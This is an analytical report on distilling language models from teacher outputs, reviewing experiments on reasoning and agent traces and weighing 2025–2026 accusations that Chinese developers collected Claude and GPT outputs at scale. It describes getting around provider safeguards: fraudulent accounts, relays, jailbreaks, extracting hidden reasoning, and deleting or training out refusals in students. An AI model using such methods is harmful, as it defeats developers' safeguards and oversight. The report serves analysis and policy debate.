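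They also trained two models only on problems that those models already solved at least seven times out of eight. The sets contained just 444 and 643 problems, yet both models improved on other tests. Since the problems gave the models little new knowledge, the researchers concluded that the students were mainly learning how to reason: how to break a problem into parts, keep a long derivation going and connect its steps. A trace with an arithmetic slip near the end still demonstrates all of this. (The sorting looked only at final answers, so many of the "wrong" traces were probably right for most of their length.)

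How a teacher produces a trace matters more than the trace's final answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared traces that a teacher wrote after seeing the correct answer with traces written without it. Students trained on the first kind scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the answer early and then justified it, which trained students to do the same on problems that came without an answer. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

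Anthropic described prompts that asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. That result suggests these reconstructions could have the same fault, even when every step is true. A distiller gets better training material by asking for a fresh solution than by asking for an explanation of an existing one.

A student model may sometimes hardly need a stronger teacher. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports a comparison by CTGT, a company that offers AI models for finance. CTGT trained one copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open American model, on text from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. It gave another copy hints about its own mistakes and trained it on its own corrected text. The two copies did equally well on a test of financial reasoning. This is a vendor's study of one narrow skill, but it fits the view that much of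 what looks like transfer is the student learning to use abilities it already has.

A few thousand answers hold only a tiny part of what a frontier model contains, but the student doesn't need most of the rest from the teacher because its own pre-training has already supplied it. The premise that outputs carry too little for distillation is therefore mistaken.

For the same reason, the base model limits how much the student gains. DeepSeek trained students of different sizes on the same 800,000 samples, and their AIME scores rose from 28.9% at 1.5 billion weights to 55.5% at 7 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. A base model that already performs well on a test may gain nothing there. In the experiment on answer-conditioned traces, a strong base model scored 95.2% before training and 95.1% after training on even the good traces. A country without a capable base model would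 get little from an output tier's answers. However, strong open-weight models are free to download, so the host of a joint project can't count on outer members lacking one.

### More examples and better teachers

A thousand examples may not always be enough. Muennighoff and colleagues reported that training on all 59,000 of their examples gave an AIME 2024 score of 53.3%, against 50.0% for the selected thousand. But the test has only 30 questions, and their 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 20, so it could easily miss a useful improvement. Selection did matter, since training on a random thousand from the same pool gave only 36.7%.

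Other models with 32 billion weights give a better idea of what larger collections can do.

| Model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | None | 26.7% |
| s1, without budget forcing | Gemini Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% |

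The two students trained on 17,000 examples differ by 20 points, which suggests that the choice of teacher and questions can matter more than the amount of data. Of the two students that learned from R1, the one trained on 47 times as much data scored nine points higher. That is a small gain per example, but a distiller who wants a competitive model may still think it worth the money.

Smaller students seem to need more examples. Guha and colleagues report scores for four releases of a student with 7 billion weights. With 17,000 examples it scored 14.3% on AIME 2024, no better than before the training. It reached 29.3% with 114,000 examples, 60.7% with about a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million. The researchers also changed their sources of questions and eventually their teacher, so the number of examples doesn't explain the whole rise. But in controlled experiments they found large gains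 from taking up to 16 answers to each question.

More answers to the same questions can replace a wider range of questions. When Yu and colleagues held the total number of attempts fixed, students did about as well with 128 attempts at each of 500 problems as with four attempts at each of 16,000. A distiller therefore doesn't need an enormous supply of good problems, at least in mathematics. It also doesn't need to check the answers carefully, since Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers and none gave a significant improvement.

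These quantities are much smaller than those in the alleged campaigns. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted are about 13 times the size of the 1.2-million-example dataset. To keep outer members from gathering as much data as a research dataset holds, a collection limit would have to be very low, and the s1 result suggests that even a low limit would still allow substantial gains on a good base model.

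A stronger model can be a worse teacher. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from R1, although R1 scored higher on their target tests. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result with token-level grading of the student's own attempts. A student with 7 billion weights improved steadily under a specialist mathematics teacher of its own size but hardly at all under a teacher twice as large. The student's and teacher's most likely next tokens increasingly overlapped in the successful run but not in the failed one.

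An outer member with a weak student might therefore learn as much from a free, open-weight teacher as from the project's frontier model. The frontier model would be most useful to members whose students were already strong and had no better open teacher to learn from, and these are the members a host has most reason to worry about.

### Coding and work with tools

Competition mathematics problems are short, and a program can check the answers. But much of the commercial and strategic value of recent models lies in longer tasks, such as repairing software or operating websites. Training data for these tasks consists of trajectories, which record each step a model took, such as reading a file, running a command or making a change.

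A small, well-chosen training set can beat a large one. *SWE-Prime* (2026) started from trajectories in which a coding agent had completed its task and picked the 10% that seemed most suitable for learning. Students trained on this selection beat students trained on all the successful trajectories, with relative gains of up to 12.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and up to 24.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, two tests of software repair. An agent can make many mistakes before it fixes a bug, and a student that copies the whole trajectory learns those mistakes too.

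Training on a teacher's reasoning helps student models with agent tasks, as it does with mathematics. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained on trajectories that included the teacher's reasoning completed 41.5% of tasks on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, while a student trained only on the actions completed 33.6%. A student can still learn a lot from actions alone, and a host can't hide actions when the user's own computer carries them out.

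Training on the teacher's full reasoning also works better than training on a shortened version. *Compress-Distill* (2026) had other models shorten the teacher's reasoning before training and found that the raw traces gave higher accuracy in every combination of teacher, student and training method. One student reached 86.6% with the raw traces, against 83.4% and 81.7% with two shortened versions. Another lost nearly seven points with shortened traces, though the students still learned from them.

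None of the students in these experiments was on the scale of a frontier model. The experiments show that agentic skills can pass to small models through text, but they don't show that a distiller could reproduce a frontier agent's ability to work on its own for hours.

### When a student passes its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues expected the teacher's ability to roughly cap what a student could learn by imitation. It usually does when the student only imitates, but a distiller can go further by adding another source of feedback, such as a program that checks whether an answer is right.

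*Dr. OPD* (2026) shows this with token-level grading. When a model with 4 billion weights taught one with 1.7 billion, the standard method left the student well behind. The paper's own method emphasized some of the teacher's signals over others, depending on whether each of the student's attempts had succeeded, and the student outperformed its teacher. In another test, the teacher was a copy of the student that had received further reinforcement learning, and one student beat it on all five benchmarks.

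An outer member couldn't apply this method to a frontier model that returns only text, but it could fine-tune on the model's answers and then use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. DeepSeek said that reinforcement learning could substantially improve its distilled models, and left this for others to try.

A teacher can also help students with problems it can't solve unaided. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), the teacher uses known correct repairs for software bugs to write trajectories leading to those repairs. Students gained 8.0 points when the training set included bugs on which the teacher would have failed without help. By contrast, showing a model the answer to a mathematics problem can be harmful. The difference probably depends on whether the trajectory still shows how to find the solution or only states it.

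These models are small, and outperforming a small teacher on a few tests is much easier than outperforming a frontier model across all tasks. Still, the results weaken the claim that a student model must always trail its teacher. When a task's answers can be checked reliably, a teacher's answers can give a student a good start without limiting how capable it becomes.

### Knowledge outside the copied domain

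Student models remain weak on facts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) tested DeepSeek's distilled 32B model on questions that depend mainly on recall, including a set on medical concepts. The model consistently did worse than a comparable reasoning model, and in several cases worse than the ordinary version or even the base model it came from. It had much better training data than the ChatGPT imitations of two years earlier, but still had the same trouble with facts.

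In some transcripts, the student wrote "Wait..." as R1 does when it reconsiders, then stuck with its first guess. In others, it considered several options and chose a wrong one. The paper argues that this happens because reinforcement learning gives a model practice in searching its own memory by trial and error, while distillation lets it copy how such a search looks. That explanation fits the examples, but the comparison can't rule out other differences in training as the cause.

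The reasoning student of Guha and colleagues shows a similar gap. Its average across 12 tests rose from 24.0% to 55.3%, but on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult specialist questions, it scored 10.2%, slightly below the 12.7% of the model it started from. It improved greatly on other tests it hadn't trained for that were also in mathematics and programming. The skill carried over more readily to new problems of familiar kinds than to unfamiliar fields.

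This might reassure a host that mainly wants to protect its model's breadth, but the host should be more careful about narrow bodies of dangerous knowledge. The targeted experiment from 2023 transferred a good deal of factual skill with about 6,000 examples because the researchers asked questions that covered the relevant material. An outer member can do the same for any subject on which the model will answer questions.

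### Refusals, safeguards and hidden traits

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and a student can learn this behaviour along with the teacher's style. The 2023 models that imitated ChatGPT produced less toxic text as their training data grew, because they learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. Their data came from general conversation, which included refusals.

Training a student on a narrow subject does not necessarily pass on the teacher's other habits. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla tested whether a student of DeepSeek V4 Flash would adopt its political censorship. They wrote pairs of matching questions, one on a subject sensitive in China and one on a similar event elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward famine and the Holodomor. Four models from American companies scored the answers for censorship from 0 to 100. On 76 political pairs, the teacher's answers to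 the sensitive questions scored 45.45 points higher than its answers to the matching ones. The difference was −1.39 for the student, which had learned only financial reasoning from the teacher, and 0.43 for the untouched base model, so the test detected no censorship passed on by the financial training.

The same would presumably apply to safeguards that a host wants to pass on. A student trained on a careful model's mathematics and code is given few examples of careful refusal. A distiller that does collect refusals can delete them before training or train the student out of refusing afterwards.

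Some safeguards can't pass to a student because they aren't part of the teacher. Providers often run a separate filter that checks requests and answers. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of questions without a filter and 8.5% with one. When the testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, the filter cut the rate from 85.9% to 4.3%. A student running on its owner's computers has only the filters its owner installs.

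Less visible traits can transfer differently. In what Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025, a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seems unrelated to that trait. The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. The finance experiment used DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, which have different base models, so it doesn't show what would happen between models that share one.

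An outer member that starts from another developer's open-weight model would not normally meet this condition. It could meet the condition later by using its first student to teach other models built on the same base. Any hidden fault in the first student might then spread to the others, even if the member had removed every visible trace of it from the training data.

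## The accusations against DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

Outsiders can repeat a distillation experiment much more easily than they can check whether a particular company trained a particular model on a rival's outputs. The rival holds the query logs, the company holds the training data, and both usually keep them private. Since January 2025, American developers and officials have repeatedly accused Chinese companies of such training, and most of their evidence consists of their own descriptions of records that nobody else can see. These descriptions have become far more detailed. They are stronger evidence that Chinese companies now collect outputs on a huge scale than that DeepSeek built R1 by distilling OpenAI's models, which is the most famous accusation.

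### R1 and the first accusation

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its general model V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models, apparently at a fraction of their cost, and American share prices fell sharply. Later that month, OpenAI told reporters it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. According to press reports, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was also investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had taken large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024.

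Neither company published what it had found. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that OpenAI had various ways to look for evidence but might have trouble proving its case.

The timing made the suspicion natural. OpenAI had previewed o1, the best-known reasoning model of the period, in September 2024 and released the full version in December. Very few other models were capable of similar reasoning before R1 appeared. However, OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have saved it. Fortune suggested that o1's visible answers, which were also written step by step, could have been enough to help train a rival.

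In April 2025, the US House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek. The committee judged it highly likely that the company had used unlawful distillation, relying on OpenAI's statement that DeepSeek employees had circumvented safeguards to extract reasoning. If OpenAI's statement is correct, it answers the objection about o1's hidden traces. But the public received OpenAI's conclusion without the account records behind it.

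### What DeepSeek told its reviewers

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

Their main evidence is a model called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained it from V3's base model without supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek gave the model problems with known answers and rewarded it for getting them right, without judging how it reasoned. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its solutions grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, so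 R1-Zero had nearly matched it on this test without, by DeepSeek's account, any reasoning traces to imitate after pre-training. DeepSeek published R1-Zero's weights, so outsiders can confirm how well it performs, but not how DeepSeek trained it.

R1 itself went through more stages, and text from another company's model could have entered at several of them.

| Stage | What DeepSeek says it used | How OpenAI's outputs could have entered |
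|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of V3's base model | Web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose | Through web pages that quote them |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers | Only through the base model |
| First fine-tuning of R1 | Thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style | As reasoning examples, which DeepSeek denies |
| Later fine-tuning of R1 | Selected samples of reasoning, plus other material from V3's fine-tuning data | As ordinary answers in V3's fine-tuning data |

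DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages it collected contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and says that V3's base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. Such accidental exposure isn't distillation, but it means the base model was not entirely free of OpenAI's influence when R1-Zero's training began.

The denial, as Scientific American reports it, covers reasoning examples from OpenAI. It leaves open whether DeepSeek used ordinary answers from OpenAI's models to fine-tune V3, or used those models to grade and filter its data. DeepSeek didn't publish its training data with the paper, so readers can't check either point.

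Those who examined the paper were mostly persuaded. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't trained on OpenAI's examples. But he said other laboratories' attempts to replicate the recipe suggested that the recipe was good enough without them. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", though he thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside its models.

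The replications refute the claim that R1 could only have come from distillation, because they show that DeepSeek could have built it without OpenAI's reasoning traces. They can't show that DeepSeek did build it that way, since a company with a working method may still use distillation to save effort.

Some researchers have looked for traces of a teacher in the models themselves. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used jailbreaks to get Chinese models to misstate their identity. DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude. The team ranked both near the top of a scale of suspected distillation, but V3 could have learned this answer from OpenAI outputs in its web data. The Jamestown Foundation also cites US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in July 2026 that the government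 had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a statistical pattern deliberately added to a model's text, so it would be better evidence than a mistaken name, but it would not show who collected the text or whether they got it directly from the model or from the web.

### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

OpenAI raised the subject again on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the same House committee. In passages The News quotes from Reuters, the company wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party services that hid the source of their requests. It also wrote that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs from American models for distillation.

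The memo also discussed Chinese developers more broadly. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that they had moved from extracting reasoning traces to longer pipelines that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences, and described networks of unauthorised resellers. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports a further claim that Chinese model providers and university laboratories were using OpenAI's models in ways that would be highly useful for creating competitors.

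This allegation is more specific than anything OpenAI said in January 2025 and concerns somewhat different conduct. The quoted passages describe employees gaining access and collecting outputs. They don't identify outputs that went into any released model, and whoever used an account associated with an employee may or may not have been acting on the company's instructions. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, summarised the memo as an allegation that DeepSeek had continued to take from ChatGPT over the past year, which would be after R1's release.

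Politicians treated the memo as confirmation of the earlier accusation. The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, said that Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek" (Taipei Times, 2026). In written testimony to the committee that April, Mahmood said that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1, and cited a paper in which the company described using external data to improve the model. External data need not come from OpenAI, so the testimony adds little to the original accusation.

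OpenAI declined to comment on the memo, and neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy in Washington responded immediately, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

### What Anthropic counted

Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic published the first detailed figures. It reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate the 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, less than 1% of the total.

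Some of the requests would be hard to explain as ordinary use. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks this was meant to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from banned subjects. The accounts also sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. MiniMax concentrated on programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A legitimate customer might also switch quickly to a better model, but Anthropic was watching the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and it says the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans.

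Seven months later the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five.

| Company | February 2026 report | September 2026 report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
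| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | | |

The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their campaigns ran for all 92 days. On these figures, DeepSeek went from the smallest of the three developers originally accused to a daily rate more than three times Moonshot's. In July 2026 it was generating as many exchanges every four or five hours as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. The February figure is therefore too old to show that DeepSeek hardly distils Claude.

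However, the counts don't measure training examples. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June. Most of them cleaned up material that Zhipu had already collected, and 770,609 passed through the part of the pipeline that extracted reasoning. Alibaba used Claude partly as an engineering assistant, to build training environments and study model designs. Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct programming environments from its own users' sessions and judge the quality of answers. All of this helps to develop a rival model, and Anthropic's terms forbid it, but only some of it produces text for a student model to imitate.

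Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June 2026, claiming the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, as Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In a September report, Anthropic said that the campaign had peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day and that Alibaba had used the transcripts to train three generations of its Qwen models. Anthropic also named SenseTime and MiniMax in that report but gave no exchange counts for them. It said that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax used a shell company to run a reseller that offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own.

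### Moonshot's relay and OpenAI's July campaign

In the September report, Anthropic says that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

Passing off Claude's answers as Kimi's deceives customers but isn't distillation by itself. According to Anthropic, Moonshot also distilled Claude by saving at least some of the exchanges, extracting Claude's reasoning from them and using it for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected users who reached its models through outside programming tools. Xiaomi answered its customers itself and later replayed their conversations through Claude. These methods give a distiller real tasks from real users, which invented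 prompts can't provide, and make the traffic look more like ordinary demand.

They also exposed the customers. One Moonshot user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether the person it tracked was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek relayed working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot had told its customers, and that DeepSeek's customers probably didn't know. A provider learns a great deal about the people who use its model, and members of a joint project would have to accept the same exposure to their host.

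OpenAI described a related campaign on 30 September 2026. According to The Tribune, it began at a low volume on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that followed a pattern designed to extract hidden reasoning. The company then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users and says it had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July. Semafor reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters the day before the surge that the company had systems to prevent distillation.

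This is tiny compared with Anthropic's figures, at about four requests per user over the two days. But the operators wanted the reasoning that OpenAI withholds, not ordinary answers in bulk. One of their methods was to move encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and ask a model there to reveal it. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek used much the same method on Claude. OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to individuals associated with Moonshot, but said it couldn't tell whether all the operators belonged to a single actor.

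### How sure the attributions are

Anthropic says it attributes each of its named campaigns with high confidence. In February it said it had relied on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This is fairly strong evidence if Anthropic describes it accurately, because a reseller's ordinary customers would be unlikely to leave these traces.

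Outsiders have to take Anthropic's description on trust. Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing its findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but the post contains only totals, summaries and one prompt approximating those Anthropic saw. In September it published a report with more detail, including descriptions of how several pipelines worked. That report gives domain names and an internet address for a network of fake dating apps, which other investigators can look up, but nothing comparable for the distillation cases. Anthropic may have good reasons for this, such as not showing the distillers which traces led to their detection.

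Shared resellers also make it harder to tell which company sent which requests. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba was using also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and in February it had described a single network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Mistakes in dividing such a network's traffic among its users could attribute large numbers of exchanges to the wrong company. The totals for particular companies are therefore less certain than the finding that large-scale collection took place.

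Anthropic and OpenAI both link Moonshot to the extraction of hidden reasoning. Their agreement makes the accusation more credible, because the two companies compete fiercely and each was looking at its own servers. But their findings aren't fully independent. Anthropic has shared technical indicators with other laboratories since at least February, so if one company's attribution was wrong, the other could have repeated the error.

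A joint project would face the same problem with its outer members. Its staff might conclude from its logs that a member was distilling the model, but the member and its allies would see only an accusation from the party that controls the evidence.

### The joint advisory

The US government took up the accusation publicly in April 2026. In a White House memo quoted by PC Gamer, it said it had information that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

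On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went considerably further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development rather than a supplement to it.

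The agencies infer this last point from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak. Scale shows how much effort a company put into collecting outputs, and reasonably suggests that it expected to benefit. Only evidence about training can show how much of the finished model's ability came from those outputs.

The advisory is most specific about DeepSeek. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled twelve named American models to train R1 and V3. The release dates of those twelve models are hard to reconcile with those of R1 and V3.

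| Models on the agencies' list | Public release | Available before R1 (January 2025)? | Available before the updated R1 (late May 2025)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Late May 2025 | No | Only by a few days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
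| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

(The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI hasn't sold models under exactly those names, and the agencies probably mean versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025.)

Most of the listed models didn't exist in January 2025, so they can't have contributed to the version of R1 that drew wide attention that month or to the original V3, which came out earlier.

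Part of the agencies' account is consistent if they mean later versions of V3 and R1. DeepSeek kept both names for its updates, releasing a new V3 in March 2025 and a new R1 at the end of May. It could have trained both on outputs from Claude 3.7, and the new R1 on outputs from the Gemini previews as well. Some outside developers suspected at the time that DeepSeek had trained the May version on Gemini's outputs.

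It doesn't explain GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 later that year, so it could have used these models for later members of the V3 family. In that case the agencies gave the wrong end date. They may also have merged reports about different periods into one list, which would be a drafting mistake and no reason to think they invented the activity. But the advisory identifies R1 as the model "released in early 2025", so readers will naturally take the whole list as an account of how DeepSeek built R1, which can't be right because R1 came out before some of the listed models.

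The list also omits o1, the model at the centre of the original dispute. The advisory therefore does little to confirm the January 2025 accusation, even though its authors have access to intelligence that OpenAI and Anthropic lack.

The agencies give no number of exchanges for DeepSeek, so Anthropic's counts are the nearest check. The 150,000 exchanges from February 2026 are fewer than a fifth of the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used for its distilled models, and they don't look like the core of a development strategy. But they include only the Claude exchanges Anthropic had detected, and a thousand good examples can be enough to improve a strong base model considerably. The July 2026 figure fits the agencies' description much better, but DeepSeek can't have trained the R1 and V3 of 2025 on outputs it collected in 2026.

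The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". Buying the outputs would have added little to that figure, since a million exchanges might cost only about $40,000. The agencies may instead mean what DeepSeek would have had to spend to create equivalent data itself, which could be much more, but they give no estimate.

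Some of the advisory's claims about other companies raise similar questions. Its list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could query without a fraudulent account. The advisory also says that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report, however, describes Moonshot's relayed requests as going overwhelmingly to Opus models. It describes only Zhipu as targeting Fable, and Zhipu gave up because of the model's safeguards. The agencies may have information that Anthropic chose not to publish. Until the agencies or Anthropic explain the difference, the claim about Moonshot and Fable deserves less confidence than the claims on which they agree.

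### Denials and the accusers' interests

The Chinese government has consistently rejected the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims of April 2026 "pure slander". In September, Martindale reports, China again denied the claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI. Neither denial addresses particular accounts or pipelines. DeepSeek's reply to the *Nature* referees is more specific, but it predates Anthropic's reports and the joint advisory, and concerns only how the company trained R1.

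Critics also say the accusers have something to gain. Chinese developers sell capable models cheaply and often publish the weights, which threatens companies that charge for access. Anthropic has also long supported controls on chip exports to China. In February it argued that people wrongly take Chinese progress as a sign that the controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. It added that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthen the case for the controls. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai highlights this connection between the accusations and export controls, and notes that Anthropic presents distillation as a national security issue.

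This is a good reason to be careful with Anthropic's interpretation, particularly its claims about how much Chinese models owe to Claude, but a weaker reason to doubt its counts. Anthropic's report of about 190 million unauthorised exchanges is also an admission that its defences let them through, which is embarrassing for a company that sells itself on safety. An analyst named Qian told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". That seems right, and it is a problem mainly for the claims about R1 and the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. Officials repeat these claims most confidently and have published the least evidence for them.

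Another objection is that American developers did much the same to others. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces a series of copyright cases. The magazine asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how DeepSeek's conduct differed materially from their own, but received no reply before publication.

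American developers also train on other models' outputs. Martindale cites a *South China Morning Post* report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The technique is the same, and the main difference is that the Chinese companies are accused of using false accounts and breaching regional restrictions. Thinking Machines probably didn't need to do either, because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights.

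## Whether a copied model amounts to an ability to develop

A country that distils a frontier model could gain a model that matches the teacher on some tasks, a shorter lag behind the frontier, or the ability to advance the frontier. Defenders of an output-only tier can concede that distillation produces a matching model and still argue that development stays inside the project, because having a copy of the current model doesn't enable a country to develop the next one.

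The student-model experiments leave little doubt that distillation can produce a model that matches the original in fields such as mathematics and programming. Distillation probably also shortens the lag behind leading developers, though nobody outside the companies has measured by how much. No public evidence shows a developer advancing the frontier through distillation alone. But a developer that spends less on catching up has more money and chips left for original work, so these gains are harder to separate than the defence implies.

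### Why distillers follow

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, considers how a company could compete with rivals that have ten times its compute. The company could invent better methods faster than its rivals, replicate their methods, or use their models, mainly by training on the outputs. Only the first could put it ahead. Epoch AI doubts that companies with less compute invent faster, because testing ideas also takes compute, and most of the compute that AI companies pay for goes to experiments.

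Timing also limits a distiller, which must get access to a model, collect its outputs and then train on them. This is a further reason to doubt the US agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that Fable 5 probably came too late for its outputs to have been used to train K3, though they could help later models. Lambert works at the Allen Institute for AI, which builds open models.

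A distiller must also do its own reinforcement learning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, says that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. A student model has to solve some problems before there are any successes to reinforce. A teacher's worked solutions get it there quickly, but a developer can also sample many attempts from its own model and train on the correct ones, though this takes more compute. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, thinks the main difficulties are building varied tasks, scoring them in ways the model can't cheat, and handling attempts that a slightly older version of the model produced. A teacher's reasoning traces don't solve any of these problems.

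In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert similarly points out that generating attempts accounts for most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that the student model has to generate them itself. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, concluded that distillation can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of the work, but not steal a model wholesale.

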